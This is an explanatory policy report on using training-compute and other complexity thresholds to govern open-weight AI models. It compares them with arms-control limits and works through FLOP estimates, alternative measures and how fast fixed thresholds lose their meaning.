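# Complexity-based thresholds and the governance of open-weight AI models and their software

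## What complexity-based thresholds are and what copying changes

A complexity-based threshold is a cutoff in a quantity that indicates how large, costly or advanced a system is. A rule applies only to systems above the cutoff. Regulators use such thresholds because they cannot inspect everything, and because size or cost is usually easier to establish than danger. Arms control has long used them, but their use in regulating artificial intelligence (AI) is recent. Once a developer publishes an AI model, anyone with a network connection can copy it, a difficulty that makers of missile rules seldom had to consider.

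### A line for missiles and a line for models

The strictest category of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among states, covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems, and they treat smaller ones more leniently. An official judging a proposed sale needs two figures, both of which an engineer can estimate from the design.

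In AI, the usual quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to do that many, so developers run many thousands of chips at once and finish in months.

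Range and payload are a large part of what makes a missile dangerous, so the missile threshold is a more direct measure of potential harm than training compute, which describes what went into a model and only suggests what the model can do. A rule could instead use a capability threshold, based on a model's performance on specified tests, but compute has practical advantages, which Kembery (2024) explains in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator has few firms to watch and need not burden the others. Compute also gives an early, rough indication of capability, so officials can call for tests before a developer releases a model or even finishes it. And computation needs physical chips, which come from a very concentrated supply chain and sit in data centres that are hard to hide.

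Every one of these attractions belongs to training. How much of the advantage survives publication depends on what exactly the developer publishes.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, step by step, until the model's output fits the data. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public.

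People often call such a model "open source", a software term that implies more than access to the weights. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use it, change it and pass it on for any purpose. Weights resemble a finished program more than source code. A user can run them and alter them by further training, but cannot work out from them how to rebuild the model, which would require at least the training data and the training code.

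In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into eight components, including compute, data, source code, weights and the people who do the work, and argue that each can be more or less open independently of the others. They argue that policy documents mostly miss this. They point to the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which equates "open source" with "open weight", and find the EU's AI Act similarly crude. The distinction matters when drafting a threshold because a developer who publishes weights lets others use the model but gives them much less of the ability to make the next one.

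Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how loosely the term "open-source" is used. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights about ten days later. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the largest open-source model on 18 July, before the weights were public. Moonshot AI's own description, *Kimi K3*, places the weights under a "Kimi K3 License". According to Thunder Compute's *Kimi K3*, a guide from a cloud-computing vendor, that licence allows research, internal use and retraining, as well as commercial integration below certain thresholds. A conventional open-source licence would have no such limit, so "open-weight" is the accurate term for K3.

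Weights can't do anything without tooling, the software around a model. Tooling consists of programs that run the model, code that retrains it, and agent software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that Moonshot published three pieces of training infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv, along with the weights. Tooling is as easy to copy as weights, but most of it is ordinary code with no training compute of its own, so a threshold set in FLOP does not cover it.

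### Why complexity slows the copying of weapons

Someone who obtains the design of a fighter aircraft still needs parts, machine tools and people who know how to use them to build each one. Gilli and Gilli (2019) make the fullest argument for how much protection this gives against copying, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*). Scholars of international relations had generally assumed that a rising state can copy its rivals' weapons quickly and cheaply because it avoids the innovator's research and mistakes. Gilli and Gilli argue that a latecomer has this advantage only when entry barriers to production are low and the innovator's know-how spreads easily, and that the growing complexity of weapons has eroded both conditions.

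Complexity raises the barriers to copying a weapon. Combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of ways parts can interfere with one another rises much faster than the number of parts, and tolerances have also shrunk. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch from the surface can spoil its low visibility to radar. This precision requires equipment that civilian industry neither has nor wants. The Soviet Union learned through the Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but could not make them because its milling machines were not accurate enough.

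Know-how is the harder obstacle. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote a remark by the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a single defector could take no more than a fragment of the knowledge. Even the original owner can lose such knowledge. When the US Navy wanted to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it found that it could no longer make a material codenamed Fogbank, which it had produced in the 1980s. Few records of the process existed, and nearly all the experienced staff had gone. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

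Their test compares two rising powers. Imperial Germany matched HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete, within three to five years, although its navy had little access to British know-how and made poor use of what it had. China had far better help when it set out in the late 1990s to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers accessed some fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs of stealth fighters. It also recruited engineers who had worked for Western firms, obtained a crashed F-117 stealth aircraft, and spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. The resulting J-20 entered service in 2017 and, according to the Gillis, remained inferior to the F-22, with older engines and a shape easier to detect from the side and rear.

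That verdict dates from early 2019, and parts of it are less certain than they look. It relies partly on anonymous sources, and the authors had little information on the J-20's radar and data processing, so they inferred a weakness there from reported trouble with its flight-control software. Their figure for the United States is harder to dismiss. In 2017, six years after the government had stopped F-22 production, the US Air Force studied what restarting it would cost. Although the United States had every blueprint and had built the aircraft before, the estimate was $10 billion, a quarter of what the country had paid to procure 194 of them.

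In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), the political scientist Robert Farley responded to the article. He accepts the argument for stealth aircraft but doubts that it applies to much else. Many industrialised countries could acquire cruise and ballistic missiles, he argues, and whether they do depends largely on how they choose to spend their resources. He also questions the comparison with the Dreadnought, which mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thinks precision-guided munitions would be the better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those. If he is right, the contrast between the two cases reflects the kind of innovation involved as well as a century of rising complexity. Mauro Gilli claimed less than the article's title may suggest. He told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't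 Steal Its Way*, that imitation is still possible but has become far more difficult.

Farley observes that treaties against proliferation exist because technical barriers alone are not high enough to prevent it. The spread of stealth fighters is limited mostly by the difficulty of engineering them, and the law adds a little. Engineering is no longer a sufficient barrier for missiles, so states set thresholds for range and payload. Officials still have opportunities to enforce those thresholds, because a state that owns one missile and wants a hundred must obtain motors and guidance sets for the other ninety-nine, and each purchase gives a customs officer or an intelligence service another chance to notice.

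### What it costs to create, copy, run and adapt a model

Building a second fighter aircraft is difficult even after building the first. Gilli and Gilli cite an estimate of about $143 million for each F-22, and stealing data would not remove that cost. With an AI model, the corresponding costs diverge, so it helps to distinguish the costs of creating, copying, running and adapting it.

Creating a large model is expensive and difficult in ways similar to those the Gillis describe. Kembery estimated in 2024 that a training run with ten times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could cost billions of dollars. Developers also need people who know from experience which of many possible designs will train well, and much of that knowledge is as tacit as any in an aircraft plant. Few organisations can do it. Kembery expected the expense to keep such models closed, because publishing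 one for free would ruin the developer financially or, at best, greatly help its competitors. Moonshot's decision to publish K3 suggests that at least some developers now think otherwise.

The storage and time needed to copy a model can be calculated from its size, and K3 is a good example because it is so large. Moonshot reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, a parameter means one weight). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, listed it as the largest open-weight release up to that time. If each weight takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the whole model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many universities, firms and some homes have, its 11.2 trillion bits would download in a little over three hours.

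The fifty terabytes that Chinese hackers reached were some thirty-five times larger than K3. Yet by the Gillis' account, China had still not matched the F-22 in early 2019, more than seven years after the last of the intrusions they list. The stolen files described an aircraft, whereas the K3 file is the model itself. It holds the result of all the expertise that went into training in codified form, and a second copy performs exactly like the first. When Gady asked the Gillis whether 3D printing threatened their thesis, Andrea Gilli answered that it might make some components easier to reproduce, since it relies on codified details and standard machines, but that no printer produces an engine or a radar. With weights, a codified file and a standard machine are enough to reproduce the whole system. Governments had faced a version of this problem before with encryption software.

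The standard machine is still expensive, however. To run K3 at a useful speed, an operator normally keeps all the weights in the memory of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that models need. A high-end accelerator with 141 gigabytes of memory holds about a tenth of the model, so the minimum is ten. Even that is optimistic, because it leaves only about 10 gigabytes for the text that the model is processing. MXFP4, the 4-bit format that Moonshot AI lists for the weights, also adds a shared scaling factor for each block of 32 numbers. If every weight used this format, the file would grow to about 1.49 terabytes and the minimum would rise to eleven accelerators. According to Thunder Compute, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many users, which rules out consumer hardware and workstations.

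K3's design does not avoid this. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with much of its network split into 896 parts called experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). As a result, it uses only 104 billion parameters per token. This saves a great deal of computation but no storage, because the next token may need different experts.

The need for ten accelerators limits the use of open-weight models less than it might seem. Compressing K3's weights further, to 2 bits each, would halve the memory it needs, at some loss of quality. Users also don't have to own the hardware, because one operator with a suitable cluster can serve thousands of people over a network. And most open-weight models are much smaller than K3. A model with 8 billion parameters, again at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, downloads in 32 seconds over the same connection and runs on a good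 laptop.

Adapting a model means changing it into something its developer did not release, called a derived model. People do this by further training, compression, merging with other models or some other alteration. The computation for further training is roughly proportional to the amount of text processed, so retraining a model on 100 million tokens takes about one hundred-thousandth of the operations its developer used to train it on 10 trillion. Retraining still requires hardware that can hold the model, and often more memory than running it, though some methods need less memory because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. Adaptation can also be quick. The American chip maker NVIDIA (2026) used its publicly available Model Optimizer software to make a 4-bit version of K3, which it published on 14 August, less than three weeks after the weights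 appeared.

Tacit knowledge still matters after a model is published. Running a cluster of 64 accelerators efficiently takes skill. Gilli and Gilli expected that states would find it hard to build AI into weapon systems because of the same integration problems that aircraft designers face, and a free download doesn't remove those problems. But the copier avoids the compute needed to create the model, which is what a compute threshold measures. Downloading K3 uses no training compute, and retraining it may use very little, so neither need approach a threshold that the original training run might have crossed.

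A threshold can therefore regulate the few who create large models, while they are visible and have much to lose. It is unclear what it can do about the many who copy, run and change those models.

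## How to choose a measure and tell whether a model crosses the line

A regulator who wants a rule to apply only to the few developers of large models has to choose a quantity that separates them from everyone else. The five main quantities that legislators and researchers have proposed are training compute, parameter count, training cost, benchmark results and the developer's revenue. Some prefer the developer's research spending. Open weights complicate the choice because an official may have a model's files without knowing who developed it, and can determine only some of these quantities from the files.

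| Measure | What it stands for | Who can measure it | When it is available | How an outsider could check a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of the training effort and, roughly, the resulting capability | The developer and whoever runs the data centre | As an estimate before training, exactly afterwards | Read the active parameters from the files, but rely on the developer for the number of training tokens |
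| Parameter count | Size of the model and the memory it needs | Anyone with the weights | At the design stage | Count the weights |
| Training cost | Money spent on one model | The developer and its auditors | As a budget before training, exactly afterwards | Estimate it from compute and chip rental prices |
| Benchmark score or rank | Performance on chosen tests | Anyone able to run the model | After training, and rank shifts with each rival release | Run the tests |
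| Developer's revenue | Commercial success | The developer, auditors and tax authorities | After the accounting year | Identify the developer first |
| Developer's research spending | Scale of the whole research effort | The developer and its auditors | As a plan before the year, exactly afterwards | Identify the developer first |

Parameter count is the easiest measure to verify. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) calculates the number of weights in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, from its published dimensions. Most of its layers have 257 experts, each made of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, which comes to 11.3 billion weights per layer. The total across all layers is 671 billion, which matches DeepSeek's figure. The check needs no help from the developer, but parameter count doesn't measure training, so a copy of DeepSeek-V3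 with random weights would have the same count and no abilities.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best first filter available. They add two practical advantages to those Kembery lists: a developer who evades a threshold by cutting compute usually gets a weaker model, and a data-centre operator can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. They want the threshold mainly to trigger notification and testing. They think it can also trigger precautions, provided developers may drop them later if they prove unnecessary, but that compute alone should generally not decide which safeguards a model ultimately needs.

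Compute can also be estimated before training begins. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, set their compute budget in advance by assuming about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). At a realistic sustained rate of 10^15 operations per second per chip, the run would use about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. An official with that plan could have predicted that the model would stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

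### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this formula to a range of open models.

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per weight per token in training. When a model processes a token in the forward pass, each active weight multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per weight. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, uses the same factor of two in its formulas for Llama 3. Training then runs a backward pass through the network to find how each weight should change. At each layer, this pass calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights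 and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The preceding layer needs the second result for its own calculations. Each of the two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per weight. The total for N weights and D tokens is 6ND.

DeepSeek-AI (2024), in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

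6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, though Meta may well have used the same formula. Llama used nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so it crosses that line, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the threshold and does not. Both models are well below 10^26, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

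DeepSeek-V3, which fell below the threshold, was probably a stronger model than Llama, which crossed it. In the developers' own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9 to Llama's 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 59.1 to 51.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It came out five months after Llama and used less than a tenth of the compute.

A model from 2026 comes much closer to the line. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

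6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 3 per cent below the EU's threshold, and the formula is not accurate enough to show whether the model crosses it. Among other things, it leaves out the arithmetic of comparing the tokens in a text with one another. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* gets 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP from 6ND, whereas *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10^23, about 31 per cent more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is designed to make those comparisons with less computation, so its correction may be smaller, but a correction of about 3 per cent would be enough to bring it to the threshold.

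An auditor with access to the developer's records can check the estimate against the chip-hours used. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s. Dividing the estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large run.

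Someone who has only the files can establish N but can't make this check, because finished weights don't show how many tokens were used to train them. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would have crossed 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Since DeepSeek used twice that many for V4-Pro, K3 very probably crossed the line too, but Moonshot would have to supply the proof.

### Why total size gives a different ranking

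In a mixture-of-experts model such as K3, the experts that are not used for a given token count towards total parameters but add almost no computation. Compute therefore depends on active parameters and the length of training, and total size determines neither. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another open-weight model that clearly shows the difference between total and active parameters.

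| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
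| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many weights as Llama but took about a quarter of the compute to train. Trinity Large is almost exactly Llama's size but took about one twenty-ninth of the compute. A threshold of 500 billion parameters would cover the two larger DeepSeek models and exempt Llama, the only one of the five trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

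Developers can also change a model's total size without changing the compute per token. Between A.X K1 and A.X K2, the Korean team raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 and kept 33 billion parameters active. A threshold on total parameters is still useful for predicting who can run a model, because memory is usually the obstacle. It is a weak guide to ability, and active parameters are little better. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's internal tests, a newer model with at most 16 billion active parameters performed about as well as V4-Pro before either had any specialised training.

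### What goes into the count

The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers only pre-training, the main run on general text. Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would put it over the EU's line, and DeepSeek did a good deal more work than that run. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. It then trained a single model to imitate them. When the error spiked during pre-training, it also went back to an earlier point and repeated some of the work.

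Which computation counts toward a threshold depends on the rule. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that there is no agreed standard for what to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's text also mentions fine-tuning and synthetic data (training text written by other models).

Heim and Koessler favour counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that later training usually adds about 1 per cent, and that other companies keep retraining the same model, which would require constant recounting. DeepSeek-V3's later training, for example, took 5,000 of 2.788 million chip hours, or 0.2 per cent. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report industry estimates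 of 10 to 20 per cent for newer models that rely on reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite evidence that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. They think the exact method of measurement matters little while compute is growing fourfold each year. This is true for most models, but the method can determine whether a model 3 per cent below the threshold crosses it, and developers have a reason to stop just below a threshold that brings costly duties.

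Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count everything a developer spends on a project, mainly because they worry that a narrow definition would encourage developers to move work into whatever the rule exempts. Distillation makes this easy, because most of the compute can go into the teacher, the model whose outputs the new one learns from. *Scaling with Collapse* gives three figures for Google's Gemma 3 12B: 1.34 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training, 2.46 × 10^24 with additional forward passes, and 5.80 × 10^24 with the teacher as well. The weights and test scores are the same whichever figure is used. If the proportions were similar for another model whose own training used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be far below the EU's line by the first method and above it by the third.

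Whether to count failed runs is harder to decide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the rejected ones contributed to the result. But a total that includes failed runs measures the project's effort rather than the model, so two identical models can fall on opposite sides of the line because one developer's cluster crashed more often.

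Casper and colleagues would exempt reused models that the developer obtained free from someone else, because their true cost is often impossible to trace and everyone already has access to them. They suggest an exception for material that the same developer released within the previous six months, since otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then count only the work done to complete it. Even with that exception, a firm that downloads K3 and improves it would start its count at zero. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, provided the developer can justify the claim.

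One proposal for the remaining grey areas is an itemised report that officials can audit, which suits a company that regulators can find. For a downloaded model with no such report, the narrow count is the only one an outsider is likely to be able to estimate, though it is easier to game.

### Cost and test scores as alternatives

Training cost has all these counting problems and also depends on prices. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.576 million for V3 is 2.788 million chip hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and Casper and colleagues note that it also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the model from which V3 learned much of its reasoning.

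Appenzeller and Perault (2025) give a more extreme case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. DeepSeek made one of its models by retraining Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama on about a million worked solutions. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final run cost under $1,000 and that all the underlying research by both companies cost close to $1 billion. The lower figure looks optimistic, because at DeepSeek-V3's GPU rental price and training speed, $1,000 pays for only about 1,500 tokens per solution, and worked solutions are often longer. But even a few thousand dollars would be a tiny fraction of the research cost.

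Cost is still useful when compute is hard to measure. A developer that pays another company to generate data may not know how many operations the work took, but it will have an invoice. Casper and colleagues therefore propose separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rule covering any model that crosses either one. A developer that replaces human-written data with machine-written data to save money will use more compute, and doing the reverse will cost more.

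A benchmark avoids the accounting that a FLOP count requires, and its score can be direct evidence of a danger. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks. The best earlier open-weight model had scored 24 per cent. An official would have learned less about cyber risk from any FLOP count, although the paper warns that K3's overall rating is uncertain because it rests on this one benchmark.

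Test scores come late. Outside testers of K3 had only about ten days before Moonshot published the weights and copies could spread. Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash matches the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when allowed to generate more text before answering.

Rank is even less stable. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model that comes first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with tools, but lags on expert scientific reasoning. A rule for "the three best open models" would cover or exempt it depending on the test. Developers can also prepare for a known test. Meta found that adding practice questions from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, late in training raised the score of its 8-billion-parameter Llama by 24 per cent, but did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. Ball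 and Ramakrishnan argue that a capability threshold can instead discourage testing, because developers have a reason not to look for a dangerous ability if discovering one triggers regulation.

### Rules that cover the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the trigger should be a property of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. Spending by such firms changes more slowly than their models, and a legislator without technical training can understand it. A rule of this kind would not need to define when a modified model becomes a new one. It could instead require regular reports on whatever the company is building.

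They also point to risks that can't be identified from the properties of a single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from a foreign spy, or let an insider sabotage its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as firms, because a lapse in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve medicines product by product because a manufacturer usually can't make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

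That comparison partly weakens Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument when a model's weights are open. A published model is more like the pill, because the developer cannot monitor or repair the copies. Their argument depends on the expectation that frontier companies will mostly build and control the systems people use, but a developer that publishes its weights gives up much of that control. A company-based rule can still govern testing, security and the decision to publish, because the company controls those stages.

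They anticipate two objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long experience of treating related firms as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to notice. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those developers.

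Appenzeller and Perault favour revenue as the measure. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that would benefit if rules exempted the young companies it invests in, but their technical argument still deserves attention. One company may do the pre-training, another the fine-tuning and a third the reinforcement learning, and developers merge models or distil them from one another. Any division of cost or compute among them is therefore partly arbitrary. Revenue belongs to one company, accountants already measure it, and a firm with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors.

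Other parts of the argument are weaker. To show that compute thresholds become outdated quickly, they cite a 2023 proposal to require approval for models above 1 billion parameters, but that threshold measures size rather than compute. They claim that revenue reflects how people use an AI system, but a supermarket chain has enormous revenue whatever its AI does. The cutoffs they discuss range from $5 million in a Colorado proposal, which they think is too low, to $100 billion in a Texas proposal and $550 billion in a congressional competition bill. The choice among these figures matters more than the choice of revenue as the measure.

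### Two hard cases

Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors and spends $1.5 billion a year on research. It trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, publishes the weights and earns $20 million from support contracts. The model crosses the EU's compute threshold, and the company crosses Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold. Colorado's revenue cutoff would cover the company, but its revenue is far below the Texas cutoff. Revenue is a poor measure even of what this company can afford, because its money comes from investors. Publishing the weights also holds revenue down, since other firms can host the model and keep the fees. A high revenue threshold would tend to exempt open-weight developers however widely people used their models.

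A thriftier start-up might also fall below the spending threshold. At DeepSeek-V3's GPU rental price and training speed, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $81 million. Even if the final run were only a tenth of the total cost, as Appenzeller and Perault think it can be, the company would spend about $810 million, still below $1 billion. The compute threshold covers both versions of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for mixed triggers, and one that applied to any developer above either a compute or a spending threshold would also cover both.

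If an anonymous account uploaded a model with 49 billion active parameters, officials could not apply a threshold based on revenue or research spending until someone identified the uploader. Training compute would also be uncertain, because a plausible range of 15 to 35 trillion training tokens gives 4.4 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which straddles the EU's threshold. If the uploader had lightly retrained someone else's open model, the accounting rules of Casper and colleagues would count almost no compute. Officials could still count the parameters and run benchmarks to see whether a rule based on either applied, but they would have nobody to notify, except perhaps the website hosting the files.

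## How long a threshold keeps catching the intended models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is fixed until officials change it, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP this year may take a tenth of that within a year or two, and new models could then have that ability without exceeding the threshold. For open-weight models, regulators also need to know how soon after the leading closed models developers release open models of similar ability, because copies of the weights stay in circulation after release.

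### How abilities slip below a fixed line

Better training methods and better data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, although the two took the same training compute. The example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from the research organisation Epoch AI. Researchers usually call such gains "algorithmic progress", but the piece attributes most of them to data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but they now filter their text heavily and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

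Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Someone has to train the teacher first, so distillation mainly helps developers who are catching up. A firm that improves downloaded weights also has a lower compute count if it has to report only its own training.

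People can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, such as by having it write out many steps of reasoning. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as models above it. The essay includes one set of results in which gains continued over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But it adds that performance tends to level off until researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual amount might waste most of it.

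Distributed training poses a different threat, because it makes compute harder to detect without changing the amount used. A developer who splits a run among many smaller sites still exceeds the threshold, but no single site looks large enough to attract attention. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposals to make data centres check their customers' identities have the same weakness. California's SB 1047 bill, for example, would have required checks only on a customer using enough compute to train a covered model.

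*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists possible responses, such as capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each is more intrusive than watching a few giant data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and a secret training run would be a serious problem for a halt. Secret training matters less for a rule on open weights, because officials know whom to ask when a company publishes a model under its own name.

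### How fast the line loses its meaning

Suppose an ability needs C₀ FLOP today and training becomes g times more efficient every year. After t years the ability needs C₀/g^t. Setting this equal to C₀/10 gives g^t = 10, and therefore

t = ln(10) / ln(g)

If training efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years. An ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could then appear in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

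The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which was long the standard reference. It covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out most of what developers have since learned about reinforcement learning and other later stages of training. Two analyses from December 2025 used quite different methods, and both found faster rates.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within each of three Llama families from Meta, whose members share methods and data but differ in compute. On average, ten times more compute added about 0.39 points of ability. Among leading models, the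 ability not explained by compute rose by about 0.30 points a year. A year of better software therefore added about as much ability as a sixfold increase in compute.

The effect of compute is the weak part of this estimate because it is estimated from four models in each family. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly gain of about 4x, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20x. Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, do not know why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Their full range runs from 1x, which means no progress, to 50x. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

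MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures more directly how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each of a series of scores on a common index of ability, the author found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across the scores was 16x a year, and the average using the author's own weights was nearly 60x. Overall, the author expected a fall of about 20x in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

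| Yearly efficiency gain | Source of the rate | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 |
| 10x | Epoch AI, best guess in the opinion piece | 1.0 |
| 16x | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 0.8 |
| 60x | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 0.6 |

The analyses differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whereas the MIRI analysis measures how quickly anyone can match an existing ability by any means, including distillation from the model that had it first. The MIRI measure is closer to what a regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know.

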